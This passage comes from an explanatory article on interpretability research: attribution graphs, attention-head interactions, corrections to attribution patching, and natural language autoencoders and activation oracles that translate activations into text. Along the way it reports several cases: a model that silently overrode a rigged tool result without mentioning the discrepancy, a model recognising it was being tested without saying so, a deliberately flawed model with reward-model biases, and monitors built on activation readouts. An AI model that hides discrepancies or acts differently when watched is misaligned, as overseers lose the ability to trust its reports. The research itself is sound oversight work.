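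Because the attention weights are fixed, the contributions that reach a feature simply add up. The words interact at the feature's threshold. With invented numbers, suppose the Texas features contribute 3, the capital features contribute 2, and the "Austin" feature becomes active only above a total of 4:

| Words kept | From Texas features | From capital features | "Austin" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
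| Dallas, capital | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Dallas | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| capital | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The contributions of 3 and 2 don't reveal it, because a network with a threshold of zero would have the same two connections and no interaction. Someone reading an attribution graph as a list of strong connections can therefore make the same mistake as someone reading a heat map.

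An input interaction score would correctly show that the answer depends on having both words. But it would give the same result for a network that had memorised the state capital for each city and never represented Texas. Masking can't distinguish these cases, since no mask removes Texas and leaves Dallas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues could distinguish them by replacing the Texas features with California features from another prompt, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also had a weaker direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both mechanisms may contribute.

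Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to study a case where two parts of the input conflict. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature that was active before the tool call influenced the answer more than an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output.

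If the problem and the tool's output simply push the score of "491" in opposite directions, their interaction is zero, even though they conflict. First-order scores would show that the problem raises the score of "491" and the tool's output lowers it. Neither first-order nor interaction scores would show that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool.

Attribution graphs hold the attention weights fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to one position rather than another. The replacement features also don't reproduce the network exactly, so part of each graph is unexplained error. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs covered only part of the mechanism.

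### Interactions between attention heads

Interaction methods can also measure interactions between a model's internal components. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads each. They studied three groups of three neighbouring layers, one each from the beginning, middle and end of the model, with 96 heads per group. Masking a head sets its output to zero. The value function is the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice US history questions from the MMLU benchmark.

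For each group, they scored 5,000 random masks, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep and measured accuracy on the remaining 111 questions. They also chose heads using LASSO, fitted to the same masks but without interactions. A third method drew 5,000 random sets of the required size and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the first 120 questions.

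The models pruned with ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy in every group at every level of pruning. With 111 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about four points, so small differences at any one level are weak evidence. The consistency of the result is better evidence, though all the comparisons within a group use the same questions and fitted functions.

Interactions accounted for more of the variation in the later layers, and the increase was mainly among heads in the same layer. Part of the within-layer interaction comes from the procedure. When Butler and colleagues remove heads, they scale up the output of the remaining heads in that layer to compensate, doubling each one's output if half the heads are missing. The effect of one head then depends on how many others are present, even if the heads' outputs would otherwise add up. The scaling applies to all three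 groups, so it doesn't by itself explain the increase in later layers. Repeating the experiment without the scaling, or replacing each removed head's output with its average, would show how much of the interaction remains.

### A second-order correction to attribution patching

Activation patching takes one run per component, which becomes expensive for models with thousands of heads or millions of features. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass. If *M* is the output score, *a* a component's activation and *δ* the change that patching would make, the true effect and the estimate are

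$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a),\qquad \hat\Delta=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

The estimate is exact only if the rest of the network responds linearly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\hat\Delta_2=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose a component has two values, both 1, which patching would change to 2, and the later layers multiply them. The true effect is 4 − 1 = 3. The slope gives 2, and the second term adds the missing 1, which is the interaction between the two values. Integrated Hessians would assign only half of this to the pair, as they did for the house prices.

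A second backward pass gives the product *Hδ* directly, without building the whole matrix. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide *δ* into several steps and correct each one. The remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps.

The next table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

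| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works very well on two of these tasks, but on factual recall it leaves an error of almost half the range. For Pythia, a single step more than doubles the error because the change in activation is too large for the approximation.

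These errors can change which components appear in a circuit. One attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words ranks 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction raises it to 12th. Attribution patching finds 95% of the 20 most important heads for the name task, and the corrected version finds all of them.

A second term that is large relative to the first can also signal an unreliable estimate. For the repeated-word head, the ratio is 1.32, well above the 0.3 at which Zhang and Wang flag an estimate as unreliable. On GPT-2, correcting only the heads flagged at a stricter limit of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement for 28% of the computation. On Pythia-410M, the limit of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

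The correction covers the curvature within one component. When two components *i* and *j* change together, their interaction is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, which is approximately $\delta_i^{\mathsf T}H_{ij}\delta_j$. Zhang and Wang leave out these interaction terms because their number grows with the square of the number of components. The terms aren't needed to rank single heads, but they affect estimates of a whole circuit's contribution.

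### Translating activations into text

Reading a list of features or a graph takes time and training. Newer methods produce sentences instead.

A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study and first practise on summaries written by another model. They then train together to minimise

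$$\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where *z* is the description and AR the reconstructor. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The objective rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, even if they are false or unreadable. Training on summaries keeps the descriptions readable. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction, so the two models don't seem to rely on a hidden code.

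The main problem is that descriptions often contain false details about the text the model is reading, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model believes or intends this way.

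In one indirect test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested, using descriptions from 50 random tokens of each transcript. More than 5% of transcripts contained such a sign on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote about being tested. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. Signs became rarer when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. On one evaluation, however, the model wrote about being tested more often than signs of it appeared in the descriptions.

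In the experiment with the flawed Haiku model, agents with a natural language autoencoder identified the cause of the flaw even without access to the model's training data, a condition in which sparse autoencoders hadn't helped. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned reward-model biases directly, but those from an autoencoder trained on a later layer did not.

An activation oracle answers questions about a model's activations, such as whether the model is aware of being tested. *LatentQA* presents this as an extension of probes, which output only a number or a single token. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that oracles trained on varied tasks matched or exceeded other interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. But the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their own oracles' scores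 by up to ten points, and that the oracles sometimes confidently invented explanations. Asking an oracle how sure it is may not help, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that in oracles whose activations the researchers had altered, the internal signal for stated confidence was almost unrelated to the signal for correctness.

A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one linear map per layer to read out which words an activation represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding the noisy gradients that distorted the map. The new version revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, such as Texas in the Dallas example, though a list of words can't show how the words are related.

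Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured what the descriptions add to the text. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a blog author's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every phrasing of the question, it was more accurate from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so descriptions have less to add when a strong model can read the transcript.

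All the abilities that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about the period of a book and the methods Qwen used on mathematics problems. A short final phase that rewarded true claims made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding such claims from the start made the descriptions vague.

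Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 finding that several methods for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Masking makes such edits and measures their effect directly, so the descriptions these methods produce are more useful for choosing which words or documents to mask than for predicting what masking them will do.

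Two leading groups have moved away from trying to explain every mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes Google DeepMind's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where progress can be measured. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, towards safety work that could have an effect within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while work on translating activations into text has progressed faster.

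The change is also a response to newer models that solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and cites a similar report from OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra. With these models, reading the answers and written reasoning may miss more of what influenced their behaviour. Anthropic already runs monitors based on text translations of activations, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
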